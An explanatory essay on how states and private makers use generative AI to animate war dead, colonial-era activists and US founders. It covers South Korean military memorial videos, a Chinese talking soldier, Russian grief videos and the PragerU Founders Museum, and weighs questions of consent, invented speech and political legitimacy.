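# How governments use generative AI to shape national memory and legitimacy

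## What does it mean for a state to use AI on national memory?

Several governments, armed forces and ruling parties now use AI to depict their country's past and the people who died for it. In November 2025, at a memorial marking fifteen years since North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island, the South Korean Marine Corps showed AI-made videos of two marines who died there. In the videos, one marine sleeps in his father's arms and the other attends a brother's wedding that he did not live to see, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Marines honor fallen soldiers with AI-generated videos*.

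These cases involve generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large collections of examples. Synthetic media means images, sound or video that someone has made or substantially altered with generative AI, whether or not the result deceives anyone. A deepfake is a realistic piece of synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The Marine Corps made two deepfakes by that definition, although it openly presented them as AI work. Some researchers use the word only for fakes that are hidden and hostile.

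Collective memory is the shared account of the past that a group keeps through schools, monuments, ceremonies and media. It can include events that no living person remembers, and governments have always helped shape it. In 2021 South Korea's defence ministry changed the official name of the Yeonpyeong incident from a "shelling provocation" to a "shelling battle", to emphasize that South Korean marines had fired back. The ministry could do this without AI because it had the authority to name the event. Such choices can affect legitimacy, the belief among the governed that those in power have a right to rule.

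Political scientists tend to use "propaganda" to mean organised communication meant to shape how people see events and persons. It may be true, false or neither. The last possibility matters here because a scene of a dead marine at a wedding is not really a factual claim that anyone could check. Disinformation is content that the person spreading it knows to be false or misleading. A memorial film can therefore be propaganda without being disinformation, even if a computer generated every frame. A film made only of genuine photographs can still mislead through what the editor left out.

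### Making a commemorative video

Making a short video of a dead person usually involves restoring a photograph, animating it, supplying a voice, writing the words and editing the whole. The later steps generally rely on less evidence about the person.

Restoration starts from an existing image. In the Chinese city of Huaibei, a main battlefield of the civil war's Huaihai campaign of 1948–49, the only surviving picture of a soldier named Zhou Yuquan is a yellowed, blurred identity photograph about an inch high. 徐 and 张 (2026) report in *AI重现英雄音容笑貌，英烈褒扬工作向数字化、智能化升级*, written for the Chinese military's newspaper, that students at a local vocational college ran it through restoration software that removes visual noise and rebuilds the texture of the face. Developers train such software on large numbers of damaged and clean pictures, so it fills a blurred patch with whatever usually belongs there.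 The outline of the head and the spacing of the eyes may come from the old print, but if the print no longer shows skin texture or the sharp edge of an iris, the software has to supply them from patterns in other pictures. The newspaper describes the result as a precise recovery of Zhou's features and expression, but there is no clearer photograph to check it against.

Colouring old photographs raises the same difficulty in a milder form. *Korean War heroes' photos to be restored* (Kang, 2023) describes a plan by South Korea's veterans ministry to restore and colour the portraits of more than 100 Korean War veterans. A restorer can match a uniform's colour to surviving uniforms, but mostly has to guess a veteran's complexion unless a relative remembers it.

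An image-to-video model then adds motion by generating frames that could plausibly follow a still picture. Training on a vast number of video clips captures how faces, cloth and light tend to change from one moment to the next. To generate a video, most current models start with random noise and remove it in many small steps until the frames fit both the photograph and the maker's written instruction. In the Huaibei video, Zhou blinks and smiles gently.

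A still portrait doesn't record how its subject smiled, so the smile in an AI video comes from other people's faces. This does not seem to weaken the video's effect on those who loved the person. *南京23岁大学生复原23岁烈士容貌，96岁母亲看到AI视频那一刻终于笑了* (紫牛新闻, July 2026) describes a 96-year-old woman whose son, an army medic, died in 1979 at the age of 23. She stayed calm as she stroked the restored colour photograph that a student brought her, but smiled when the outlet's reporters showed her an AI video they had made of her son smiling.

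Recreating a person's voice depends largely on whether a recording exists. Voice-cloning systems convert a sample of speech into numbers that describe the voice, then use them to read any text aloud in that voice. The IRIS Lab, a research group at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, notes that current systems such as Meta's Voicebox can do this from a few seconds of speech. DeepBrain AI, a Korean company that sells memorial avatars, asks for one photograph and ten seconds of audio, though it has a commercial interest in making the process sound easy. A sample this short gives evidence of the voice's pitch and texture, but much less evidence of how the person spoke when tired, amused or afraid.

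When makers have no recording of a person's voice, they invent one. The Huaibei students also built a talking likeness of Chen Shihe, another soldier who died in the campaign, and modelled his voice on dialect intonation and the speech of servicemen of his generation. The voice may well suit a man of his time and background, but it may not resemble Chen's own.

Invention matters most in the script, because it attributes opinions to the dead person. The museum at the Huaibei battlefield keeps Chen's combat file, his relatives' recollections and his written commendations, which can support statements about where he fought and how he died. The students connected the likeness to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so that visitors can question it. When a pupil asks whether he was ever afraid, the figure answers that every sacrifice is worth it so long as the country is safe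 and its people live in peace. 徐 and 张 cite no document in which Chen expressed that view.

South Korea's defence ministry focused more on family in July 2023, when it first used AI to recreate a dead serviceman. Major Park In-cheol, a fighter pilot, had died in a training accident in 2007, and his father, also a pilot, had died in another in 1984. Asia Economy's *"Mom, Don't Worry"... Reunion with Pilot Who Died* recounts that in the ministry's film, Park tells his mother that he has met his father, that he is happy and that she should not skip meals. Commercial services also create videos in which the dead deliver messages written by the living. Arab News' *Grieving South Koreans seek comfort in AI videos of deceased loved ones* (2026) describes a customer of the Seoul company Vaice who wrote a message for his dead grandfather to deliver to his father. It included an apology for having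 opposed the father's wish to become a hairstylist, so viewers hear the grandson's words as an apology from the grandfather, the only person entitled to make it.

Editing joins these parts to music, captions and, often, scenes that no camera recorded. This practice is not specific to political films. *Recreating a 70-year love story frame by frame* (Chang, 2026) presents a short film for which filmmakers and Google DeepMind recreated a couple's unrecorded past. But the editor of an official film also decides whether to show real photographs alongside generated scenes, and whether to add captions identifying which is which. Without those captions, viewers may give the generated scenes some of the trust they give the photographs.

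### Why rulers care about the past

A government can use the founders, sacrifices and enemies in its national history to justify its rule. A ruler who appears as the founders' heir seems to hold office by more than force or luck. The sacrifices of earlier generations create an obligation, which citizens can meet through loyalty or sacrifices of their own. Enemies, especially old ones who might return, make a strong ruler look necessary.

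Shaping national memory is most useful to governments that cannot base their legitimacy on free elections. *Historical Narratives as Part of the Digital Strategies of Authoritarian States*, an essay published by Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, examines China and Russia. The Chinese Communist Party tells a story of humiliation by foreign powers followed by national "rejuvenation" under its own leadership. The Russian government focuses on the Second World War as the "Great Patriotic War", in which the Soviet Union suffered, triumphed and saved the world. Both stories justify the government's course without involving citizens in choosing it. The essay also says that AI now helps to spread these stories, though for Russia it mentions AI images of war heroes without identifying a specific one.

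The most systematic evidence on how rulers turn history into video comes from Turkey, and it mostly predates generative AI. *Film-Making the Nation Great Again* (Hintz and Dræge, 2025) examines how populist authoritarian leaders justify staying in power when the golden age they promised has not arrived. Hintz and Dræge argue that incumbents use "selective revivification", bringing chosen episodes of the past to life on screen so that their rule looks both necessary and legitimate. They argue that video suits this purpose better than speeches because it conveys a lot of information quickly and carries strong emotion. Political scientists had concentrated on speeches and largely overlooked video.

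The study draws on more than 11,000 YouTube videos that six institutions of the Turkish regime shared between 2005 and 2022. It focuses on all 134 videos built on narration. Hintz and Dræge first used counts to establish when these institutions took up video as a strategy, how they distributed it and what it contained. They then compared the videos closely, looking for common historical themes and production techniques.

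Narrated films made up little more than one percent of the output, so the argument rests on what the films have in common, not on how many there are. Their shared features are reasonable evidence of a strategy, at least in one country, but they cannot show that the strategy worked on viewers.

*What's Past Is Pro-Regime Prologue*, a conference paper on over 5,000 videos from Turkish government institutions, finds that the videos pair great national strength with great threat. Their stories of glory, peril and sacrifice present the incumbent as the rightful inheritor of the past, a strong performer in the present, and a guarantor against enemies inside and outside the country. The two themes work together politically because strength gives people a reason to admire the ruler and danger gives them a reason to keep him, even though a nation so strong ought to have less to fear.

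In August 2020, for example, Turkey's Directorate of Communications, the presidency's public relations office, released a video called "Red Apple" for the 949th anniversary of the battle of Manzikert, where the Seljuk Turks defeated the Byzantine Empire in 1071. The red apple is an old nationalist symbol for a goal still to be won. New Lines Magazine's *Turkey's Chase for the 'Red Apple'* describes scenes of Turkic archers on horseback, Ottoman infantry in the First World War and then the modern army, with President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's voice over the pictures. The director of communications spoke of a nation that had made history "from Manzikert to July 15". July 15 is the date of the failed 2016 coup against Erdoğan, so the phrase places the coup's defeat in a line of national victories almost a thousand years long. *Rewriting history* (Ozer and Ozcetin, 2024) analyses three of the Directorate's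 historical videos and treats the office as in effect an arm of the ruling party.

Television was used for a similar purpose on a larger scale. The state broadcaster TRT tried several times to make a historical drama that fit the ruling party's values before it succeeded with *Resurrection Ertuğrul*, a hugely popular serial that began in 2014 and whose hero comes from the generation before the Ottoman Empire. Carney (2018), in *Resur(e)recting a Spectacular Hero*, stresses that the government also used the serial well beyond television.

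### What AI adds to older methods

States altered pictures of the past long before generative AI, and the best-known examples are Soviet. A photograph from 1937 shows Stalin walking beside the Moscow–Volga Canal with Nikolai Yezhov, the head of his secret police. After Yezhov fell from power and was executed, retouchers removed him and filled the gap with water. David King's *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997) collects many such pairs of original and altered pictures. Retouchers also improved pictures of Soviet victories. When Yevgeny Khaldei photographed Soviet soldiers raising a flag over the Reichstag in 1945, one officer seemed to be wearing two wristwatches, which suggested looting. Retouchers removed one of the watches and added smoke before the picture was published.

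Retouching photographs with blades, ink and airbrushes was slow. A retoucher could remove Yezhov from a photograph but could not make him speak in favour of his successor. To show a person moving and speaking, a state needed actors, sets and money, as TRT did, and viewers knew they were watching an actor. Generative AI can show a dead man's own face, or a close likeness, and make him appear to speak for himself.

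Costs have also fallen, though the available figures are not strictly comparable. The private studio behind the Park In-cheol film needed about a month to make it in 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Diovistudio Facilitates Reunion Between Fallen Pilot and Mother*. Its chief executive said the company used a method that "draws virtual faces in the desired form" rather than an ordinary deepfake. Kim (2026) reports in *AI “grief videos” turn mourning into a $390 service in South Korea* that, three years later, a Korean family could buy a video of a dead relative for $390. At that price, a town council or a regiment can afford the kind of video that once required a broadcaster.

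Generating a clip is now quick, but finding out who the person was still takes as long as it ever did. The Huaibei project ran for half a year, which the team spent partly on checking archives and collecting material at the cemetery and partly on its interactive system. An institution in a hurry can skip the research into the person without making the finished video look any worse.

### Five degrees of state involvement

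Not every patriotic AI video is the work of a government, and it would be a mistake to credit the state with all of them. Five degrees of involvement cover the range:

1. A state body makes the material itself, as the South Korean Marine Corps did for Yeonpyeong.
2. A state body commissions it. The defence ministry's television channel broadcast the Park In-cheol film, but an outside studio created the likeness.
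3. A ruling party makes it. In 2022 a video circulated in South Korea in which an "AI Yoon Seok-yeol", a likeness of the sitting president, endorsed a candidate of the ruling People Power Party. It belongs here if the party's own campaign produced it.
4. Private makers produce it and the state promotes it, for instance when a ministry reposts a volunteer's clip or a state broadcaster gives it airtime.
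5. Private makers produce it and no state role is known. Fokht (2026), in *Russian families use AI to ‘resurrect’ loved ones killed in Ukraine*, describes one such practice.

The distinction between party and state can matter legally. Na, in *Jihyun Park*, reports the opposition's complaint about the Yoon video. The opposition leader argued that if the president had tolerated its production, he had broken his duty to stay neutral in elections, and that if he had not known about it, the candidates had still broken the law on false representation. The distinction matters much less in China, where the Communist Party directs the government.

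Placing a video on this scale requires reliably tracing it to the body that made or ordered it. Sometimes press reports identify that body. In Huaibei, the city's veterans bureau launched the project and a college team carried it out, which makes it closest to a commission, although the college was more a partner than a contractor. In October 2026, a video circulated in the city of Jiaxing that showed Li Xiongwei, a policeman whom a suspect had stabbed to death in 1998, at the wedding of his son, now a policeman himself. The likeness urged the son to be a good officer and to guard their home for him. 长江云新闻's *牺牲民警28年后AI影像出席儿子婚礼* (2026), an item from a provincial state broadcaster's news service, does not name the maker, and the line about being a good officer would fit a video ordered by either the family or the police force. If the family ordered it, it is a private work that state media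 promoted, but if the police force did, it is official.

A video's place on the scale can also change. A family's tribute moves from the fifth degree to the fourth when a ministry shares it, even though the video itself hasn't changed. A video belongs in the fifth degree if nobody has found a state role, but the state may still have had one. A government that wants to benefit from a video without having to answer for it has good reason to leave the maker unnamed.

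## How do governments bring back the dead to honour them?

South Korean public bodies have made or sponsored a series of digital resurrections since 2023, using AI to make dead people appear to move, speak or act. Some of the videos show servicemen whose parents are still alive and can supply photographs, or agree or object to a video. Others show activists who opposed Japanese colonial rule between 1910 and 1945. For many of these activists, the makers had little more than a police photograph to work from, and had to look for a descendant if they wanted anyone's permission.

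### The pilot and his mother

In July 2023, the defence ministry released a film in which Lee Joon-shin talks to a likeness of her dead son, Major Park In-cheol, on a monitor. A few years earlier, she had watched a television documentary that used virtual reality to recreate dead relatives, and had thought she would like to see her son that way. According to Asia Economy, she asked him how it had been to meet his father, and told him he had been admirable except for leaving her too early. When she said she wanted to meet him again, the likeness told her to look at the western sky, where he would be waving, probably a reference to his death over the West Sea.

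The studio that made the likeness works mostly for advertisers. *Diovistudio Facilitates Reunion Between Fallen Pilot and Mother*, published by the same newspaper under its English name, The Asia Business Daily, describes one of the studio's insurance commercials. The studio used recordings of the actress Youn Yuh-jung in her twenties to put her face and voice from that age onto a body double. Youn saw the result at a preview and was very satisfied with it, according to the studio's chief executive. Park could not judge his own likeness, and his mother could give only her own opinion of it.

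The newspaper reported that the film touched the public deeply. The conversation contained no open political appeal, but it may still have served the ministry. Nobody in the reported conversation asks how the accidents that killed Park and his father happened, and the son tells his mother not to be sad because of him. Lee may not have wanted to raise the accidents on camera. But whoever wrote the son's words, the ministry had an interest in showing a man who died in its service saying that he was happy.

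### Smiles for prison photographs

In 2023, the Ministry of Patriots and Veterans Affairs and the food company Binggrae held a belated graduation ceremony for 94 activists whose schools had expelled them for joining the independence movement. According to Daum's *Student independence activists get very belated graduation*, the ministry counts 2,596 student activists, and the ceremony covered those who had left an identifiable photograph and whose descendants agreed to take part.

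For Liberation Day in August 2024, the anniversary of the end of Japanese rule, the partners chose 87 activists whose deaths in prison are recorded in the state's merit archive and whose last picture is a prison photograph on a Japanese surveillance card, The Asia Business Daily reports. The colonial authorities used these cards to track activists. The Asia Business Daily's *The Faces of Independence Activists in Japanese 'Surveillance Cards'* reports that 6,264 of the cards turned up by chance at South Korea's national police headquarters in the early 1980s. The choice therefore depended partly on whom the Japanese had photographed and which cards survived.

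A specialist in hanbok, the traditional Korean dress, helped Binggrae create real garments, and the makers then digitally replaced the activists' prison uniforms with them. Design Compass' *First Wearing of Liberation Uniform* (2024) describes how the worn expressions in the prison photographs also became soft. Jeon Hye-seong, who ran Binggrae's advertising planning team, hoped that people would now remember the activists with "the shining faces of heroes". The four-minute film had about 4.28 million views and more than 4,000 comments by Liberation Day, two weeks after its release.

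The descendants received framed copies of the new portraits, according to the campaign's own description in Ads of the World's *dress to remember*. That is different from agreeing to a portrait beforehand, as the families of the expelled students had done for the graduation. The restored images are also now in the official merit records, according to the same description. This seems to deserve more attention than the film did, because people who consult a national record expect evidence, while viewers of a company's video know it is meant to move them. If a restored portrait appears in the records without the prison photograph beside it, a later reader could mistake an invented expression for a real one.

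The National Museum of Korea handled the same material more carefully in 2025. Its exhibition for the 80th anniversary of liberation included AI videos that made five activists who died before 1945 appear to smile, but it also displayed the original cards. Visitors could see the only known photograph of Yu Gwan-sun in prison and a series showing Ahn Chang-ho's health declining from one imprisonment to the next. The series is evidence of what prison did to Ahn, which a video of him smiling hides. But his jailers took those photographs for their own purposes, and Koreans can reasonably want a portrait of him that his jailers did not stage. Displaying the cards with the videos addressed both concerns for visitors, though a video shared online without the cards does not.

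Private creators also depicted these figures. In June 2024 an Instagram user posted images of the poet Yun Dong-ju camping under the stars and Kwon Ki-ok, Korea's first female pilot, planting the national flag on the moon. The veterans' ministry's official account commented on the images, according to The Asia Business Daily. That August a YouTube channel released a 44-second video in which eight activists break into smiles and shout "manse", or hurrah. The video passed 250,000 views in two days.

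For Liberation Day 2025, the mobile phone operator SK Telecom worked with the Independence Hall of Korea, a museum of the independence movement, on a video about the return of Korea's government in exile. The video was based on a cloth that members of that government had signed to mark their return. SK Telecom coloured black-and-white photographs of five of the signatories, who had spent decades in exile, and used AI to recreate their voices, as The Asia Business Daily's *Independence Activists' Images and Voices Revived Through AI Technology* describes. A company executive, Kim Kyungduk, then linked the nation's independence to "AI sovereignty", which Kim said SK Telecom would help maintain through its own technology, so the tribute in effect also promoted the company.

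### Yeonpyeong: from a family photograph to a speech on readiness

The Marine Corps wanted the country to remember the Yeonpyeong shelling as a battle well before it made its videos. Yang reports in *Yeonpyeongdo Shelling Provocation → Officially Renamed as Shelling Battle* that the corps had repeatedly proposed the name that the defence ministry adopted in 2021. The change recast Lance Corporal Moon Gwang-uk and Sergeant Seo Jeong-woo as casualties of a victory rather than victims of an attack.

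At Daejeon National Cemetery in November 2025, the Marine Corps showed its videos of the two men to about 280 people, including the families, veterans and the defence minister. In one scene, Moon sleeps in his father's arms, his face peaceful, while his father strokes his hair. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Marines honor fallen soldiers with AI-generated videos at 15th anniversary* describes the photograph behind this scene, which was taken on Moon's last leave, about a month before he died at 18. In it he gazes indifferently into the distance. The article does not explain how father and son sat in the photograph, so the Marine Corps may have invented the whole embrace or only the sleep, the movement and the expression.

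The scene of Seo at his brother's wedding is less likely to mislead viewers than the change to Moon's face. Seo died in 2010, before the wedding, and anyone who knows that will know he was not there. The change to Moon's face is harder to notice, and someone who saw only the video might believe that his last leave included that moment.

The Marine Corps made the videos to comfort the families, and many people wept as they watched. Moon's father said it felt as if his son were right next to him. The newspaper does not mention whether the Marine Corps asked the parents beforehand. The parents probably cooperated, since a snapshot from a son's leave is the kind of picture a family keeps.

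At the ceremony, the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said that "true peace must be backed by strength" and promised a perfect state of readiness against any threat. Some of the families shared his concern with security, so it would be unfair to say they were merely used to deliver this message. Moon's father hoped the event would remind people that North Korea was still watching for chances to strike. Seo's mother, Kim Oh-bok, had served on the veterans' ministry's policy advisory committee. Her March 2024 newspaper column, *Remembering the 55 warriors in the Yellow Sea*, credited the government's annual ceremonies with raising "security awareness".

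The likenesses did not argue for any policy, at least in the newspaper's account. They smiled, posed for photographs and slept, and living people made the connection to defence. The talking soldier in Huaibei, by contrast, tells schoolchildren that every sacrifice is worth it. Still, the videos showed only the marines and not the two civilians the shelling also killed, which fits the official description of the event as a battle.

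The next anniversary ceremony, on 23 November 2026, allows a rough comparison. *연평도 포격전 16주년…국방부 차관 “해병대 준4군체제 차질 없이 추진”* (전, 2026) lists a programme of flowers and incense, speeches, words from the families, a memorial performance and the marines' anthem, but no AI video. The vice-minister of defence again promised readiness, and this time he also promoted a reform that would give the Marine Corps a standing close to that of a fourth branch of the armed forces. The Marine Corps commandant presented the reform as a way of carrying on the history made by the two men's sacrifice. Officials evidently did not need AI to connect the dead to defence policy. The earlier videos may have made the connection more moving, but comparing the two ceremonies does not establish whether they made it more persuasive.

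### Independence heroes in a modern school

By then South Koreans had also seen hostile uses of the same tools. In February 2026, AI videos mocking Yu Gwan-sun circulated online. Her grandniece, Yu Hye-kyung, told reporters that she felt as if a knife or an awl were piercing her heart. According to The Asia Business Daily, one citizen worried that people might mistake a future image of Yu saluting Japan's Rising Sun flag for a real event. Other posts ridiculed Kim Gu, a leader of the government in exile. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI mockery of Korean independence activists hard to punish under current laws* points out that the law offers little remedy.

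That August the Daejeon Metropolitan Office of Education released a friendlier 90-second video, "Heroes Come to School". It shows Yu as a smiling pupil in uniform, Kim Gu as a principal and Yun Bong-gil as a teacher. Ahn Jung-geun, who assassinated the Japanese statesman Ito Hirobumi in 1909, is a member of the archery club. At the end they shout "manse" with pupils and citizens outside the education office. The office took part in every stage from planning to production, and had already made AI videos for Parents' Day and Teachers' Day. The Asia Business Daily's *Yu Gwansun in School Uniform, Principal Kim Gu* reports more than 200,000 views a day.

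The office wanted pupils to see the activists as living presences and to feel that the values they died for continue in ordinary life today. The message is mild, but it makes present-day institutions look like what the activists were fighting for. Kim Junggwon, the official who led the project, said the team took care not to damage the activists' image, depicted the national flag accurately and followed AI ethics strictly. He did not mention asking relatives, though Yu's grandniece had spoken publicly about AI videos only six months earlier and would have been easy to find.

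### Russia's private market

In Russia, private sellers make AI videos of soldiers killed in Ukraine and sell them to the soldiers' families. Customers send photographs, sometimes with a voice recording. The seller runs them through widely available AI tools, corrects the visible errors by hand and adds music, captions, military symbols or a scripted message. Meduza's *Widows of Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine are using AI*, which draws on BBC reporting, describes clips in which a dead soldier thanks his wife, says goodbye to his children and climbs a staircase into the sky.

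Fokht reports that the videos sell for 200 to 10,000 roubles, or about £2 to £100. One seller, Ulyana Lebed, says she earns 150,000 to 200,000 roubles a month, roughly double the average wage. Many families cannot easily make the videos themselves because international AI tools have become hard to access from Russia. Many of the sellers also have relatives who are fighting, missing or dead.

The husband of Katya Jin, a blogger with 10 million TikTok followers, disappeared at the front. She posted a clip of a snowy Moscow street where billboards announce the end of the war and a woman embraces a returning soldier. Her family's story then helped to sell similar videos. Meduza adds that Jin took part in a paid campaign against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny before the full-scale invasion. This shows she had accepted political work, but not that anyone in government paid for her videos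 of soldiers.

Neither Meduza nor Fokht reports a Russian ministry, military unit or state broadcaster ordering or promoting the videos. Fokht notes that the authorities generally try not to draw attention to soldiers killed at the front. This may be because so many have died. The BBC, the news outlet Mediazona and a team of volunteers have verified at least 225,000 Russian military deaths in the war. South Korea's defence ministry could honour two marines by name in one ceremony, fifteen years after an attack that it blamed on an old enemy. A similar official programme in Russia would draw attention to the scale of the deaths in a war that has not ended.

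The private videos may still help the Russian government. Nearly all of them portray the soldiers as heroes defending their country and loved ones, and they usually leave out Ukraine and the destruction there. Many Ukrainians who saw them were appalled, and one told the makers they should be ashamed. Yet a widow's video does not necessarily express support for the war. Jin's clip uses the Kremlin's term "Special Military Operation", but it depicts an imagined end to the fighting.

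### Does it comfort the living?

Makers and families defend these videos mainly as a comfort, and the evidence is mostly what people said soon after watching them. In South Korea the parents spoke at official events or on a ministry's programme, where it would have been hard to express disappointment. Russian customers, who had paid for their videos, gave the BBC more divided views. One mother said it was "an illusion" that technology could help her accept her son's death. A widow said that an AI-generated photograph for her husband's headstone had not helped her psychologically, although she hung two others in her bedroom. Another woman thanked AI for the chance to be with her husband. Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who studies the subject at the University of Cambridge, told the BBC that it is unclear whether such images help people with grief or deepen it.

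Recognition is a better argument than comfort for digitally reviving the independence activists. Colonial rule deprived some of them of their education and left others with a prison portrait as their last image. A state can make some symbolic amends, but it can do so without animating anyone. In August 2026, Binggrae and two ministries created honorary passports for 30 activists who had died abroad and never returned. *Binggrae Launches Campaign to Mark the 81st Anniversary of Liberation* (Kim, 2026) reports that 33 descendants were to receive the passports and plaques of appreciation. The passports are a way to acknowledge what the activists lost in exile without inventing new expressions or opinions for them.

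Supporters also hope to reach young people. The Daejeon video found an audience, but its view count doesn't measure whether pupils learned what Yun Bong-gil did. Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shall androids dream of genocides?* that generative AI lets people create memorials cheaply and in several languages, and can supply images where a memorial has few. They discuss genocides and war crimes, and don't test the possibilities and risks they describe, but several of their concerns apply closely to the Korean videos.

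Makhortykh and colleagues include prisoner intake photographs among the sensitive material that may be problematic to reuse in new public or commercial content. They cite altered portraits of inmates of Tuol Sleng, a Khmer Rouge prison in Cambodia, which sellers offered online as wall art. Binggrae, a food company, acted far more respectfully and gave its altered portraits to the activists' descendants. Still, the activists had been photographed as prisoners, and the company later used their faces in a campaign that also promoted its name.

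Makhortykh and colleagues also borrow an idea from the French critic Roland Barthes, who wrote about the small accidental details, such as a missing button, that make a photograph affecting. Moon Gwang-uk's indifferent look on his last leave was such a detail, particular to him, and the Marine Corps replaced it with a generic expression of peaceful sleep.

### Who can consent?

Inventing speech raises a harder problem than inventing a smile, because speech attributes definite thoughts to someone who cannot correct them. *Artificial intelligence and remembrance*, a lesson for pupils aged 15 to 18 from the federal department Veterans Affairs Canada, suggests that makers avoid putting words into real people's mouths "without consent and strong historical justification". The Park film would be hard to justify by that standard. Lee's participation might count as consent, if a mother can give it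 for an adult son, but no historical record could support the son's account of meeting his father after death.

A defender of the film could say that Lee knew she was talking to a likeness and wanted the conversation anyway. That is a good argument in her case, but a weaker one for the pupils in Huaibei, who ask a likeness of a dead soldier whether he was afraid and may take the reply as information about him.

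The Canadian lesson also includes the questions of whether it matters how long ago a person died and whether makers need the family's consent. As the decades pass, a false portrait hurts fewer people who knew the subject, but fewer people remain who could recognise it as false. Yu Gwan-sun died in 1920, and her grandniece's distress suggests that a portrait can hurt a family generations later, even when nobody remembers the subject personally.

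Pupils then discuss whether students, museums, relatives and governments should all follow the same standards, and whether they have equal power to reach an audience. They clearly do not, since a Russian widow can post a video to her followers, while the South Korean Marine Corps can show one at a national cemetery with the defence minister present. That seems a good reason to expect more from a government, including a clear record of what it invented and whose permission it obtained.

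Makhortykh and colleagues recommend that people guide and review any use of AI in memorial work. In South Korea, the people who guided it worked for ministries, companies and an education office that had their own messages. Reviewers can catch an inaccurate flag, but they are unlikely to stop a message they want to send. Critics in a democracy can object, but disputing a minister's defence policy in front of a weeping parent is awkward. A family might welcome a video of their son but not want it shown at the same event as a speech on military readiness. Korea JoongAng Daily does not mention anyone offering the Yeonpyeong families that choice.

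## How do governments retell the national past with AI?

Yu Gwan-sun's grandniece could tell reporters how the mocking videos affected her, but nobody has the same standing to speak for John Adams, who died in 1826, or for an unnamed Chinese soldier of the 1940s. When a government animates people like these, consent matters less than who writes their words and who chooses which of them appear. The White House made its videos with a sympathetic organisation, while Chinese state media often pick theirs from what private users have already posted.

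### The Founders Museum

The Founders Museum opened in June 2025 in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the White House. NPR, the American public broadcaster, counted 82 paintings, including portraits of all 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence, and more than 40 AI videos. Visitors scan a code beside a portrait to play a video of the person portrayed talking about his or her life.

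PragerU, a conservative media organisation and not a university, produced the videos. The radio host Dennis Prager and his producer founded it in 2009 to teach conservative values in five-minute lessons. Its chief executive, Marissa Streit, described the project to Cella for *PragerU Created Exhibit for White House With the Help of Production AI* (2026). Vince Haley, director of the White House's Domestic Policy Council, had suggested hanging paintings to commemorate the signers. Streit replied that people would walk past a portrait with "a little blurb right next to it", and proposed making the portraits talk.

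Streit did not name the software, saying only that the first and last videos used completely different programs. In 404 Media's *White House Partners With PragerU to Make AI-Slopified Founding Fathers*, Hany Farid, a specialist in synthetic media at the University of California, Berkeley, guessed from how the results looked that they came from HeyGen, a service that makes talking heads. When 404 Media tried HeyGen on screenshots of Adams and Martha Washington, the mouths moved in much the same way. The makers had only painted faces to work from, and no recordings of the people portrayed in the museum.

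Each video closes with the White House logo and a notice thanking PragerU and the Department of Education. The notice also says that the partnership does not imply government endorsement of PragerU. This disclaimer distances the government from PragerU's other work, but it doesn't show viewers which of the words are Adams's.

### What John Adams did and did not say

In one video, Adams says "facts do not care about our feelings". The line is a version of a slogan that Americans associate with Ben Shapiro, a conservative commentator who also presents PragerU videos.

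Adams did say something similar. "Facts are stubborn things" is among his best-known phrases, and it is the title of Mackowski's (2026) essay on his insistence on truth. Adams used it in 1770 while defending in court the British soldiers who had fired into a crowd in Boston. He went on to tell the jury that their wishes and passions could not alter the evidence.

PragerU could therefore answer that the video puts Adams's thought into modern words. But Adams's real phrase was available and is better, and the modern one has a political history of its own. Adams was challenging his own side when he asked his neighbours to acquit men they hated, whereas conservatives today mostly aim Shapiro's slogan at their opponents. Viewers who recognise the slogan will hear Adams joining one side of a present-day quarrel, and others may think he coined it.

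It is hard to say who chose the line. Streit told NPR that the videos were a joint effort by White House experts and PragerU scholars, who drew on widely used historical sources. Brendan Gillis, director of teaching and learning at the American Historical Association, objected that the scripts mix surviving quotations with new commentary, and that viewers can't always tell which is which. Streit replied that viewers should understand the portrayals as "careful interpretations" based on letters, speeches and other writings of the period.

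That defence would be reasonable if the museum's promoters also described the videos as interpretations. According to the description of PragerU's episode *Declaration of Independence*, Jefferson and Franklin will "tell the real story" of what happened inside Independence Hall. *America’s 250th Anniversary Resources for the Whole Family*, a list from WallBuilders, an organisation that promotes the country's Christian heritage, recommends the museum as the founders' stories "in their own words". Gillis was worried about this mistake, and people who admire the museum are passing it on to families.

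Invented remarks can also make a historical figure duller. Mercy Otis Warren, a playwright and historian, described America after the 1787 constitutional convention as a "restless, vigorous, luxurious youth" without the experience to act with dignity. Karin Wulf, a historian at Brown University, told NPR that the bland remarks about patriotism and liberty Warren makes in the video are far less potent than what she actually wrote. The printed card that goes with Warren's portrait does better, noting that she denounced slavery and strongly opposed ratifying the Constitution.

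Betsy Ross's card shows another advantage of print. It presents the story of Washington bringing her a sketch of the flag as a legend that no definitive evidence supports. A historian can include that caveat when writing in the third person, but a portrait speaking as Ross can't easily do so, because she would have known whether Washington came to her shop.

Producers can recreate a historical figure's voice without inventing the words. In 2023 the French newspaper Le Monde worked with IRCAM, a sound research institute in Paris, to recreate Charles de Gaulle's radio appeal of 18 June 1940, of which no recording survives. An actor read a text reconstructed from documents, and software turned his voice into de Gaulle's. A government ministry could also limit synthetic voices to documented words or, more simply, show quotations on screen in a different colour from the rest of the script.

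### What the cards leave out

By June 2026, schools and other hosts could put up their own copies of the museum. The White House's *Founders Museum Installation Guide* (2026) explains how to print 83 portraits with biography cards and hang them in gold frames. It includes a bingo card for children to tick off portraits as they watch the videos. Streit told Cella that schools, several states and American embassies had put up copies.

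The card for Thomas Jefferson is about 300 words long. It covers his studies in mathematics, philosophy, law and languages, and mentions that he asked on his deathbed whether it was the Fourth of July. It omits slavery, although Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people during his life.

Slavery comes up on other cards, generally when someone opposes it. Samuel Huntington resists the slave trade as governor of Connecticut, Stephen Hopkins wants to ban the import of slaves into Rhode Island, and Benjamin Rush is an abolitionist. Martha Washington frees her late husband's slaves, as he had wished. On his card, Arthur Middleton manages a rice plantation in South Carolina and rebuilds it after the war, with no mention of the enslaved people who worked there.

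The clearest exception is the card for the poet Phillis Wheatley, which describes how slavers kidnapped her in Africa at age seven and says she thought slavery an obstacle to true freedom. Seth Cotlar, a historian who publicised the Adams line in July 2025, had complained to 404 Media that the line-up at that point was almost entirely white men and left out people such as Wheatley. The makers either were already preparing her portrait or added it in response to the criticism.

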